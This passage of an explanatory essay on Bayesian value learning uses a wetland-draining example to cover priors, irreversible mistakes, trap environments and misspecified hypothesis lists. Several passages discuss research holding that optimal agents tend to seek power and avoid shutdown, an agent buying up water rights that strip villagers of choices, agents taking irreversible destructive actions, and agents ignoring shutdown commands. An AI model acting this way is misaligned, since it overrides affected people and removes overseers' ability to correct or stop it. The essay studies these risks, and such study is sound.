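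Chen's planner knows which state is the catastrophe. The wetland agent knows that drained land stays drained, but at p = 0.99 it regards that as a success, so it sees no danger to avoid. If its prior implied that the district was slowly starving for lack of farmland, keeping the marsh would look like the safe action in a declining setting, and the agent might well gamble.

### What a waiting agent does in the meantime

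An agent that postpones draining the wetland can use the time to prepare. Suppose it can acquire either a digger or a set of pumps. The digger can cut drains or reopen old channels, so it adds 2 to the final result whichever candidate is right. The pumps are useful only for drainage and add 3 if u1 is right. If the agent will learn which candidate is right before deciding whether to drain, the digger is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 at any p, and the pumps are worth 2.7p. The agent therefore prefers the digger when p is below 2/3. More generally, an agent with a spread-out prior prefers resources that are useful under most candidates, while one with a confident prior prefers specialised tools.

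Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, give a general treatment. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function R assigns a number to each. They define the power of a state s as

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1 - \gamma}{\gamma}\, E_R\left[V^*_R(s, \gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

where γ is the discount factor and V*_R(s, γ) is the most discounted reward that an agent pursuing R can collect from s onwards. They subtract R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent draw between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state from which the agent can settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the expected maximum of two draws.

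This is again the expectation of a maximum, as in the economists' V(0). Turner and colleagues average over reward functions to describe what optimal agents tend to do, whatever their goals. A value learner has its own probabilities over goals. If it will learn the right goal on reaching s, it should value reaching s at exactly the average of V*_R(s, γ) under its prior, which gives it a direct reason to seek power in this sense.

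Their main results show that if the options after one action include a copy of those after another, with different states in the same arrangement, then the first action is optimal for at least as many ways of distributing the rewards among the states. Most reward functions therefore favour not breaking a vase at the start. For an agent that cares about its long-run average reward, most also favour not being shut down. So the reasoning that leads an agent to spare the marsh can also lead it to avoid being shut down.

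Turner and colleagues assume that the agent is perfectly optimal, that its environment is finite and fully observable, and that one set of options contains an exact copy of another. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the optimality requirement and covers any way of deciding that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes.

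Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, comes closer to a result about resources. If one option expands the range of results an agent can bring about in every direction, an agent with randomly chosen goals will almost certainly take it. Acquiring money, energy or computing power roughly fits this description. Free information never narrows the range, so gathering evidence and gathering resources are two cases of the same tendency. But most real options open some possibilities and close others, and the theory often cannot rank such options without more information about the agent's goals. The choice between the digger and the pumps is one such case, because it depends on p. Tarsney expects the theory to predict more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

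In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) doubts that these theorems support fears of a catastrophe. An agent may value having options without wanting enough power to disempower humanity, just as most people like money but don't rob banks. Thorstad also objects to counting states. If the shutdown state were replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave, the same counting argument would imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are much alike, then counting states was a poor guide to begin with. Finally, we can infer little about what a particular agent with particular goals will do from the proportion of rearranged reward functions that favour an action.

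These objections seem right about the counting argument, but they have less force against a value learner that averages over many goals. Such an agent's choices depend on which goals its prior contains. It gains nothing by going to Dreamland if none of those goals depends on how many sheep it counts, but it would have good reason to go if its designers had given every state an independent random value. We don't need to count rearrangements to predict that the wetland agent will buy the digger, because the digger is useful for both of its candidate goals.

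An agent that keeps its own options open can take options away from other people. Suppose it spends the waiting period buying all the upstream water rights so that it can later irrigate fields or flood the marsh. This helps under both u1 and u2. The villagers can no longer decide what to do with the water, but neither candidate utility function counts that as a loss, and the definition of power covers only what the agent can achieve. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet formally understand when power-seeking agents tend to disempower others.

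An agent may also have reasons not to disempower people. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow, whose work Thorstad discusses, points out that doing so might close options for the agent too, because it would have fewer others to interact with. A value learner also needs people as a source of evidence, which gives it a reason to let them vote, object or switch it off (the off-switch game makes this precise). But that reason weakens as the agent expects to learn less from them, and at p = 0.99 it expects to learn very little.

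## Why later learning does not repair an early mistake

If u2 is right, the district's votes will eventually lead even an agent that starts at p = 0.99 to favor u2. Bayes' rule corrects a wrong prior surprisingly fast as long as informative evidence keeps arriving. But the wetland may be gone by then, and correcting the agent's beliefs won't restore it.

### How fast evidence overcomes a prior

The easiest way to follow the correction is to use the logarithm of the odds between the two candidates. If each piece of evidence is independent of the others once we know which candidate is right, then

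$$\ln \frac{P(u_2 \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n)}{P(u_1 \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n)} = \ln \frac{P(u_2)}{P(u_1)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(e_i \mid u_2)}{P(e_i \mid u_1)}$$

The prior sets a starting score, and each piece of evidence raises or lowers it. In the wetland example, a vote for restoration adds ln 3, or 1.10, and a vote against subtracts ln 2, or 0.69. If u2 is right, 60 percent of votes favour restoration, so a vote adds 0.38 on average. An agent with p = 0.99 starts at −4.6 and needs about 12 votes to reach even odds. With p = 0.999999, it starts at −13.8 and needs about 36. Making u2 ten thousand times less probable only triples the number of votes needed.

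Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, gives a general bound. A learner forecasts a sequence one symbol at a time, using the average of its candidate forecasters weighted by their current probabilities. Call this average ξ, call the true source μ, and let w be the prior probability of μ. Hutter measures the error at step t by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of the probabilities that ξ and μ give to each possible next symbol a:

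$$h_t = \sum_a \left(\sqrt{\xi(a)} - \sqrt{\mu(a)}\right)^2, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} E[h_t] \le \ln \frac{1}{w}$$

The total expected error over an infinite future is therefore at most 4.6 when w is 0.01, and at most 13.8 when w is one in a million. The proof relies on μ being one of the forecasters averaged in ξ, which means ξ gives every sequence at least w times the probability that μ gives it. So the logarithm of μ's probability divided by ξ's never exceeds ln(1/w), and Hutter shows that the summed errors are at most the expected value of that logarithm. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) bounds the total error for a source without randomness, under one simplicity prior, by the length of the sequence's shortest description, in bits, times ln 2.

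If the source has no randomness, it is also easy to bound the number of mistakes. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, considers a learner that always predicts the symbol it thinks most likely. When its prediction is wrong, it has given the true symbol a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the probability it gives to the sequence so far. That probability cannot fall below w, so the learner makes at most 6 mistakes if w is 0.01, and at most 19 if w is one in a million.

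Hutter extends the error bound to decisions. If the loss at each step lies between 0 and 1, and someone who knew μ would lose nothing, a learner that minimises its expected loss will lose at most 2 ln(1/w) in total, or 9.2 when w is 0.01. But this bound assumes that the learner's choices don't affect the sequence. The learner is like a person deciding each morning whether to carry an umbrella. Leaving it at home may mean a wet walk, but it doesn't change tomorrow's weather.

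### Merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a related result about people who have different priors and observe the same events. According to *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), even if two people's forecasts begin far apart, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any single event shrinks to zero with probability 1 as they observe more.

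The events can concern the whole infinite future. Leike gives the example of a learner estimating the probability that all ravens are black. At any time it has seen only finitely many ravens, but if all ravens are black and the true source has a positive prior probability, its belief that they are all black approaches certainty.

The theorem requires absolute continuity, which means any event that the learner considers impossible must really have zero probability. This is stronger than allowing for every possible observation. Suppose a coin lands heads two thirds of the time and a learner is certain that the figure is one third. The learner considers every finite sequence of tosses possible, but gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of two thirds, so its forecasts never improve. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that absolute continuity is essentially necessary for merging.

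For a value learner, these results apply to forecasts of what it will observe, and those forecasts may not depend on which utility function is right. While the reward-learning agent described earlier keeps the land, its forecasts have zero total error, yet p never changes.

### Good predictions after a bad action

Suppose instead that the agent drains the wetland on its first day at p = 0.99, that u2 is right, and that the district goes on voting about other marshes. After a few dozen votes, the agent is almost certain of u2. It forecasts the next vote about as well as anyone could, and it correctly values draining the wetland at −10. Its total forecasting error stays within Hutter's bound, but the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur. The agent's largest errors came at the start, when it made the irreversible decision to drain the wetland.

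Leike proves a more general result of this kind. Under the same condition on the prior, an agent's estimate of the value of the policy it is following converges to the true value. Its estimates for policies it does not follow need not converge. It may wrongly believe that another policy is worse, never try that policy, and so never find out. (In the wetland example the agent does find out, because the votes are evidence about both options, but it can no longer choose the other one.)

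### Heaven or Hell

Without further assumptions, no learning algorithm can guarantee that an agent will avoid the early mistake. Plaut and colleagues show this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell." An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing it can observe beforehand indicates which is which. The agent therefore cannot safely take an untried action or safely ignore it, because the action may lead to either outcome.

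Theorists measure such failures by regret, the reward the best policy would have collected minus the reward the agent collects. They usually call a class of problems learnable if some algorithm's regret always grows more slowly than time, so that the average loss per step goes to zero. Leike gives a version of the problem in which the reward at every step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell. After m steps, an agent that chose the left-hand door has a regret of 0 if Heaven was on the left and m if it was on the right. Choosing the right-hand door reverses these numbers, and tossing a coin gives an expected regret of m/2 either way. A prior determines which door the agent chooses, but if the prior favours the wrong door, the agent loses 1 at every step forever.

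Plaut and colleagues sort the ways around this problem by the assumption each one makes. Most theorists assume that the agent can recover from any error, so later learning can repair an early mistake. They may reset the agent to its starting point from time to time, or consider only environments where it can get from any state to any other. Leike's condition for recoverability compares an agent that always follows the best policy with one that follows the worst policy until time t and then switches to the best. The difference in the value they can still obtain must shrink to zero as t grows. If it does, and the discounting meets some further conditions, an agent whose expected performance approaches the best available will also have regret that grows more slowly than time. Leike's condition is demanding for an agent with a fixed discount factor such as 0.9, because the agent's horizon never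 lengthens and recovery has to keep getting faster.

Other researchers assume disasters are possible but give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid them. The agent may know exactly which actions are catastrophic, or it may know one safe policy. The remaining option is outside help. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm, for example, asks a mentor when a situation is unfamiliar.

An agent may also do without a mentor if it can decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies a learner that can abstain, in a setting where a single action can do arbitrarily large harm. It gives two impossibility results, on why caution is necessary and on its limits, and a cautious algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than time if the inputs come from a fixed distribution. Abstaining helps only when it is safe, so this solution still depends on some prior knowledge. In the wetland example, the agent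 can abstain safely by keeping the land.

### A standard that an agent in a trap can meet

If regret is too demanding, we could ask only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it is. This is asymptotic optimality. Write V*(h) for the best value still achievable after history h, and V^π(h) for the value of continuing with the agent's policy π. The strong form requires that, with probability 1,

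$$V^*(h) - V^{\pi}(h) \to 0$$

as the history grows, in every environment of a given class. The weak form requires this only of the average difference over time. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only standard for general agents that is neither trivial nor dependent on a choice of prior.

Because V* starts from the agent's present situation, an agent in a trap meets the standard perfectly. All its actions are equally bad, so any of them is optimal. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this standard, an agent in Hell would count as a success.

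Asymptotic optimality can also lead an agent into traps. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value close to the maximum. Under this assumption, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent, with probability 1. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it no longer has recurring, recognisable opportunities to bring about its destruction with even a small fixed probability. For weakly optimal agents, they prove that the event happens or stops being accessible at a regular frequency.

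Suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after n tries, although it keeps getting the chance. Some computable environment looks exactly like the true one up to that point, but one more try there brings maximal reward forever. The agent's guarantee covers that environment too, so the agent cannot ignore the possibility. It must therefore try everything infinitely often, including anything that might destroy it. If each try has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 tries is less than 1 percent.

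The conclusion depends on the agent being unable to rule out any computable environment in advance, which may seem a strange requirement. As a child, one of the three researchers wondered whether jumping from a great enough height would enable him to fly. He never tested this, so he could not be certain that he wasn't missing something wonderful.

Cohen and colleagues give an example of how a Bayesian agent can stop testing such ideas. A safe action always pays 1/2. A risky action pays 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability 1/2 to the date never arriving. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start is worth 0.5875, versus 0.5 for always playing safe. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and receives 0, the probability that the date will never arrive is 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent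 stops trying the risky action.

Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable, given the alternative. Leike accepts the same dilemma, in wording suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal. The Bayesian agent avoids the trap because its prior lets it dismiss some possibilities without checking them. But a bad prior can also lead an agent to dismiss the truth, as the wetland agent does when it dismisses u2 at p = 0.99.

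### When only the utility function is unknown

These results about action concern agents that don't know how their environment works. A value learner that does know can identify the irreversible actions before taking any of them. Heaven or Hell has two irreversible actions, and the wetland has only one.

If both choices were final, knowing the environment would not help. Suppose the agent had to either drain the wetland today or give it to a trust that could never drain it. Even if the agent could predict the physical results perfectly, it would still face the Heaven or Hell problem, except that it would be uncertain between two utility functions instead of two environments.

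The argument about asymptotic optimality also partly applies to value learners. The proof's deceptive environment only has to differ from the true one in its rewards, so the agent could know all the physical facts and still be unable to rule that environment out. This requires that the agent learn about its goal from rewards and that the hypothesis class include utility functions that depend on the whole history, as Dewey's formula allows.

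A small version of the result needs only two candidate utility functions. Suppose the agent learns only from rewards and we require it to be asymptotically optimal under both u1 and u2. If u1 is right, keeping the land forever is not asymptotically optimal, so the agent must drain it at some point. Until then it sees the same rewards under u2, so it must drain the land under u2 as well. It is then in a trap and satisfies the requirement.

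Votes make a large difference. Suppose an informative vote arrives every period and the agent keeps the land until the posterior probability of u1 reaches 99.9 percent. If u1 is right, the agent will eventually drain the land. If u2 is right, an unlucky run of votes could mislead it, but we can bound the chance. Under u2, each vote has a 0.4 probability of being against restoration, which doubles the odds on u1, and a 0.6 probability of being for restoration, which divides them by three. The expected odds after a vote therefore equal the odds before it, and the chance that the odds ever grow by a factor of K is at most 1/K. For an agent that starts at p = 0.6, the odds must rise from 1.5 to 999, so the chance that it wrongly drains the land is at most 0.15 percent. For an agent that starts at p = 0.99, the bound is about 10 percent.

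The rule works only if there is a reliable source of evidence that doesn't run out and keeping the land remains safe in the meantime. The designers would also have to impose the rule, because an agent that follows Dewey's formula with a discount factor of 0.9 would drain the land at once at p = 0.99.

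## Priors over a finite list written by designers

Waiting for 99.9 percent certainty protects the wetland only if the agent's hypothesis class includes u2. When designers write that class by hand, this protection depends on whether they thought of u2.

The designers of the wetland agent listed two whole utility functions. Roboticists more often list features, which are measurable aspects of a situation, and leave the agent to learn how much each one matters. The reward in state s is then

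$$R(s) = \theta_1 \phi_1(s) + \theta_2 \phi_2(s) + \ldots + \theta_k \phi_k(s)$$

where φᵢ(s) is the amount of feature i in that state and θᵢ is its weight. The prior is a probability distribution over the weights. If the features were tonnes of grain and number of marsh species, weights of (1, 0) would roughly give u1, weights of (0, 1) would give u2, and weights in between would describe a district that cares about both. Two features therefore cover infinitely many utility functions, but all of them ignore the marsh's value as protection against floods.

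### Priors in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

Ramachandran and Amir put the prior directly on the reward in each state. Their program treats an expert's action as more probable the better it is for the expert:

$$P(a \mid s, R) \propto e^{\alpha Q^*(s, a, R)}$$

Here Q*(s, a, R) is the highest expected discounted reward the expert can get after taking action a in state s if R is right, and α measures confidence in the expert's skill. The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over all observed actions.

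If designers know nothing about the rewards, Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior between −Rmax and Rmax. If most states hardly matter, they prefer a Gaussian or Laplace prior centred on zero. For planning problems, where a few states are goals and the rest are worth little, they suggest a beta prior, which puts most of its probability near the two ends of the range. For a reward r, with x = r/Rmax, the last three are

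$$P_{\text{Gaussian}}(r) \propto e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}, \qquad P_{\text{Laplace}}(r) \propto e^{-|r|/2\sigma}, \qquad P_{\text{beta}}(r) \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{x(1-x)}}$$

This beta prior is symmetric, so it expects as many goals as non-goals, which is an odd fit for a problem with few goals.

All four priors give every state the same average reward, so draining the wetland looks as good to the agent as any other policy until evidence arrives. The priors differ in how much evidence the agent needs before it believes that a state is very bad. With a standard deviation of 3, a Gaussian prior gives a reward below −10 a probability of about 0.0004, and a Laplace prior gives it 0.0045. An agent with the Gaussian prior therefore needs evidence about ten times as strong as an agent with the Laplace prior does. A uniform prior with Rmax = 5 gives such a reward a probability of zero, so no evidence can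 convince the agent that a state is that bad, even if it is and even though the uniform prior looks like the most neutral choice.

In their basic form, these priors also treat the rewards of different states as independent, so the learner would learn nothing about this marsh from a vote about the marsh next door. Ramachandran and Amir instead use an Ising prior for adventure games. This prior, borrowed from the physics of magnets, links the rewards of neighbouring states. Once the player has picked up the treasure, for example, it no longer matters whether the door is locked, so two states that differ only in the lock should have similar rewards.

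Designers may use a prior without ever writing one down. An earlier algorithm by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell returns a single reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prove that this function is the most probable one under a Laplace prior if the expert behaves optimally and the algorithm is given the expert's whole policy.

### When the right candidate is missing

If the designers leave u2 off the wetland agent's list, p is 1. Draining now is worth 10 and draining after one period is worth 9, and the agent expects to learn nothing by waiting, so it drains at once. Even ten votes in a row for restoration, which have a probability of about one in ten million under u1, would not have stopped it, because Bayes' rule only compares candidates on the list and u1 is the only one.

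A longer list can fail even if the agent waits. Suppose the designers omit u2 but include u3, which counts wildfowl for the district's shooting club. Draining scores −10 under u3. If u3 were right, 95 percent of votes would favour restoration, compared with 20 percent under u1. In fact u2 is right, and 60 percent of votes favour restoration. Each vote for restoration divides the odds on u1 by 4.75, but each vote against multiplies them by 16. After 24 votes for and 16 against, an agent that began with even odds gives u1 odds of more than 1,000 to 1. This meets the 99.9 percent standard, so the agent drains the land. Yet if u1 were right, only about 8 votes for restoration would be expected, and the chance of 24 or more would be below one in ten million.

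We can calculate which candidate will win. Let q(e) be the true frequency of evidence e, and define

$$D(u) = \sum_e q(e) \ln \frac{q(e)}{P(e \mid u)}$$

D(u) measures how badly candidate u forecasts the evidence and is zero only for a perfect forecast. With independent observations, the logarithm of the odds on u1 over u3 changes by D(u3) − D(u1) per observation on average. In the example, D(u1) is 0.38 and D(u3) is 0.56, so the odds on u1 grow without limit. Nearly all the posterior probability ends up on the listed candidate with the smallest D, even if its forecasts are terrible. D does not depend on which actions each candidate ranks highest, so acting on the candidate with the smallest D may do the most harm.

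### Robots with a missing feature

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues studied this failure with a robot arm in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Twelve people guided the arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's list had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. Each could have a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, which left 19 different combinations after rescaling. The robot started with a uniform prior over them.

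It also estimated a number β, which the researchers call situational confidence. For a path x with total features Φ(x), the likelihood is

$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) \propto e^{-\beta\, \theta \cdot \Phi(x)}$$

where θ · Φ(x) is the cost of the path. A large β means that people nearly always choose low-cost paths, and a β of zero means that they choose at random. Many earlier methods fix β in advance. If the robot estimates it instead, a path that no combination of weights can explain lowers β for all of them.

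When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, the robot inferred the right weights with high confidence from 10 of the 12 demonstrations. They then asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, a feature that was not on the list. The robot's probabilities spread almost evenly over the 19 combinations, with the lowest values of β, so it could detect that its list was missing something.

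The result was worse from a different starting position, because some of the paths that avoided the person's body also happened to avoid the laptop. From one such path, the robot concluded with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Other people moved the cup straight past the laptop, and the robot was much less confident when it used all 12 demonstrations. An agent can therefore use varied demonstrations to detect a false explanation, but not if it acts after the first one.

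The robot could also be too uncertain. Closeness to the table was on its list, and the lowest-cost path lowered the cup to table height immediately, but most people lowered it gradually because that felt natural. After one demonstration, the robot was still unsure what they wanted, and it needed all 12 to settle on the right weights.

In another study, 12 people corrected the robot arm by pushing it during a task. One version of the robot learned equally from every push, and another learned less from pushes that its features could not explain. When the relevant feature was missing, the second version ended up significantly closer to the correct behaviour (p = 0.001). When the feature was on the list, the two versions did not differ significantly. People also reported less unwanted learning from the second version, but they did not rate it as better at completing the task or understanding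 what they wanted. This makes sense, because ignoring a push prevents a false lesson but does not teach the robot what the person meant.

### Unforeseen inductions

Even if the right candidate is on the list, the training data may not identify it. Soares calls this the problem of unforeseen inductions and illustrates it with an old parable about a program trained to recognise tanks. Its training pictures showed empty woods on a sunny day and woods with tanks on a cloudy one, so it learned to measure brightness. Designers of a value learner could make the same mistake by rating happy people highly and suffering people poorly but forgetting to include machines that imitate happiness. Designers may overlook such examples because they are so obvious.

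Suppose the wetland agent learns from the district's past decisions, and in every case the plan that produced the most food was also the best for the marsh. Both candidates predict the decisions equally well, so the odds between them remain the same as in the prior. More data of the same kind may not help. Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that several reward functions are typically compatible with the same policy, so even complete knowledge of how someone behaves can leave their goal ambiguous.

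Soares's proposed remedy is ambiguity identification, in which the agent notices that its data do not settle a question that matters, and asks. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues discuss a precise version called KWIK ("knows what it knows") learning in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The learner keeps a set of plausible hypotheses, answers only when they all agree, and otherwise asks a human. With n hypotheses that each give a definite answer, every question rules out at least one, so the learner needs at most n − 1 questions. Such a learner would be safer than the agent that drains the wetland at once at p = 0.99, because it would ask about draining while u2 remained plausible.

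The guarantee requires one of the hypotheses to be correct. If u1 is the only candidate, or if draining is the best action under every listed candidate, the learner finds no disagreement and drains without asking. Taylor and colleagues add that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple hypothesis classes. One variant partly relaxes the requirement of a correct hypothesis, but the number of questions can then grow exponentially with the number of features.

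An agent might also ask the wrong questions. Soares imagines one that asks about wind patterns in its first week and elevation in its second, and asks whether people need brains only long after its programmers have lost interest.

Recent work in robotics uses demonstrations to choose the questions. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) observe in *Robots That Know What to Ask* that features people attend to vary little between demonstrations, while neglected features vary widely. Their robot measures each feature's variance and compares it with simulations in which the demonstrator did or did not care about that feature. It then names the features that the person probably neglected and requests new demonstrations. It has to ask because high variance could also mean that the person really doesn't care about the feature.

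In a study with 12 people, the new demonstrations improved the robot's reward function by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst test paths. The reward function got worse by 0.018 when people gave demonstrations without guidance, and by 0.016 when the robot first showed them its current behaviour. These effects are small, and the researchers made sure that the robot always named the right feature, so the study tested whether asking about a neglected feature helps rather than whether the robot can identify one.

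A few months later, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) turned the same diagnosis into a prior. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, assigns a flat prior to the weights of neglected ones, and uses a narrow Gaussian around zero for features that a language model considers irrelevant. It then asks people to choose between two paths that differ mainly in the neglected features. In simulation, this prior beat the standard method by 13 percent after five questions, averaged over 20 settings, and by 30.8 percent in the best case.

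The narrow Gaussian improves on the earlier system, which removed supposedly irrelevant features altogether. If the language model is wrong about a feature, answers can still move that feature's weight away from zero. But both systems need a list of candidate features, and neither can generate a question about flood protection unless someone has listed it.

### Discounting evidence that nothing explains

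When β is close to zero for every candidate, the evidence is almost equally likely under all of them, so the robot that Bobu and colleagues built ends up with a posterior almost equal to its prior.

Whether discounting the votes is safe depends on the agent's prior. In the wildfowl example, an agent that discounts them stays at even odds instead of becoming nearly certain of u1. But if u1 is the only candidate, the agent stays at p = 1 and drains the land.

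Discounting the votes can even remove the agent's reason to wait. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.6 on u1 and 0.4 on u3. If it trusts the votes, it waits for one. If it decides that votes carry no information and it has no other source of evidence, it gains nothing by waiting, so it drains.

Bobu and colleagues also suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification when its confidence is low for every candidate. This is a better response before an irreversible action, provided that the agent follows the answer. Ryan Carey has described agents that ignore a shutdown command because their prior omits the right reward function. Low confidence is also a less reliable warning when the list is long, because some candidate will explain almost any single piece of evidence. Nor can the agent tell from low confidence whether the list is incomplete or its model of human behaviour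 is wrong.

### A catch-all candidate

Designers could reserve some probability, say 1 percent, for a catch-all hypothesis that every listed candidate is wrong. Choosing what this hypothesis predicts about votes is easy. Suppose it gives each vote an even chance of going either way, and the only other candidate is u1. If 60 percent of votes favour restoration, the catch-all typically becomes more probable than u1 after about 13 votes, which is a useful warning that u1 may be wrong.

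But Dewey's formula also requires a utility for every outcome. If the catch-all assigns zero to every outcome, draining has an average utility of 9.9 and keeping has 0, so the agent drains before the alarm can sound. Averaging over all conceivable utility functions does not help either. If every function that favours draining has an equally probable mirror image that favours keeping, each pair cancels out.

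The designers could instead assign draining a large negative score under the catch-all. If the catch-all has a probability of 1 percent, that score must be below −990 for the agent to decide against draining. But the catch-all would then be another ordinary candidate, one that favours leaving things alone, and the designers would have chosen the size of that penalty arbitrarily. It would also favour the wrong action in a drought if the marsh could survive only with new channels that nobody could later fill in.

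### Growing the list

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), which presents an earlier version of Bobu's method, describes reduced learning as a first step. Ideally, a robot would also identify the missing feature and add it to its model, but a single correction gives very little evidence about what that feature is.

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu et al., 2021) describes a system that helps a person control a robot by guessing their goal from a list. When none of the listed goals explains the person's input, the system hands back full control, watches the person finish the task, and adds the new goal to its list. This works because the person is already at the controls and can demonstrate the goal. A demonstration comes too late if the agent has already done something irreversible, such as draining a marsh that people wanted to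 keep.

Language models can propose candidate goals before anyone demonstrates them. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2024) describes a system that adds goals to its list during a conversation and removes those it considers unlikely, undesirable or unsafe. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) presents GOOD, a method that updates a probability distribution over goals written in ordinary language. In three kinds of assistance task, tracking goals explicitly matched people's preferences better than relying on the conversation alone. But removing a goal carries the same risk as leaving it off the original list, because a goal removed by mistake has zero probability until the system adds it again.

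Bayes' rule does not determine how much probability a new candidate should get. Suppose the wetland agent starts with only u1, sees six votes for restoration and four against, and then adds u2 with a probability of 0.1. If it counts only future votes, p is 0.9, and it drains at once if it expects only one more vote. If it also counts the ten past votes, the probability of u2 rises to 0.84 and the agent keeps the land. Counting the past votes seems right if someone forgot to include u2. But if a program invented u2 to fit those votes, they are much weaker evidence for it. Bobu and colleagues warn that a robot that keeps revising its list may overfit to what it saw most recently.

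Inverse reward design treats the reward function that designers wrote as evidence of what they meant, but it still needs a set of possible meanings that includes the right one.

The simplest precaution is to start with a longer list. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) compares two robots that must decide whether to follow a person's orders, one with missing features and one with irrelevant extras. The robot with missing features obeys less than it should and may do worse than one that always obeys. The robot with extra features obeys more, and it still does better than one that always obeys. This suggests that designers should include candidates they doubt. They could even include every utility function a computer program can calculate, but no uniform prior can cover an infinite list, so they would have to decide which candidates deserve more probability.

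## Priors that favour simple utility functions

Theorists usually decide by simplicity: the longer a candidate's shortest description, the less probability it gets. A description here is a computer program that takes an outcome and prints the number that the utility function gives it. The Kolmogorov complexity of a utility function u, written K(u), is the length in bits of the shortest program that does this. A simplicity prior sets

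$$P(u) \propto 2^{-K(u)}$$

so each extra bit halves a candidate's probability. AIXI weights environments in the same way. If the programming language never lets one complete program be the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, even over infinitely many candidates.

Theorists like this prior because it gives some probability to every utility function that a program can compute. The agent can therefore learn u2 even if its designers never thought of it, or of flood protection.

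Any prior over an infinite list of utility functions must favour short descriptions to some extent. At most ten candidates can have a probability of 0.1 or more, and at most a thousand can have 0.001 or more, so for any given probability, all candidates beyond some length must fall below it. But a prior could meet this requirement and still prefer longer descriptions up to a million bits. The requirement therefore does not justify the particular rate of 2^−K, which affects the agent's early actions.

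No algorithm can compute K(u) for every u, because there is no general way to tell whether a short program that is still running will ever print anything. A real agent would therefore have to approximate this prior.

### Ten bits against the wetland

Farm output is easy to define because a program only has to add up the harvest, whereas the health of a wetland depends on water levels, species and seasons. Suppose u1 takes 20 bits and u2 takes 30. Real utility functions would take far more, but only the difference matters here. The odds on u1 are then 2^10 to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and p is about 0.999.

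An agent that has a discount factor of 0.9 and expects to learn the right candidate after one period waits only if the odds on u1 are below 10 to 1. To bring the odds that low, evidence would have to divide them by 102.4, which takes log₂ 102.4, or about 6.7 bits. A vote for restoration provides log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, so the district would have to vote for restoration five times in a row before the agent made its choice. If the agent expected just one more vote instead of a definite answer, it would need 8.8 bits. The agent has no evidence on its first day, so it drains.

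Requiring the agent to wait for 99.9 percent certainty doesn't help. Odds of 1,024 to 1 correspond to 99.902 percent, so the agent meets that requirement before anyone has voted.

Ten bits of extra length would hardly matter to an agent that only made forecasts, since Hutter's bound on total error grows by just 0.69 per bit. They would also matter less if the designers had written u2 in larger units, since multiplying u2 by ten offsets about 3.3 bits.

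### How long a description of human values is

If the right utility function is much longer than cruder alternatives, a simplicity prior is biased against it. If the difference is 1,000 bits, the agent would need about 1,800 of the district's votes on average to reach even odds.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite writers in computer science, philosophy, neuroscience and economics who have argued that human values are complex. Their own example is our ability to judge when someone is acting irrationally, which, like social skills, feels simple but is very hard to write as an algorithm. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account of human values and biases would have to specify how strong this effect is in each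 situation and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

However, the length of a description depends on what the program can refer to. Without a world model, a program must define water and living things before it can refer to a marsh. If the agent already has a detailed world model, the program for u2 can refer to the part that represents the marsh. The relevant measure is then K(u | w), the length of the shortest program for u given the world model w. If this shortens the description of u1 to 12 bits and that of u2 to 15, the odds on u1 fall to 8 to 1, and an agent that expects to learn which candidate is right will wait.

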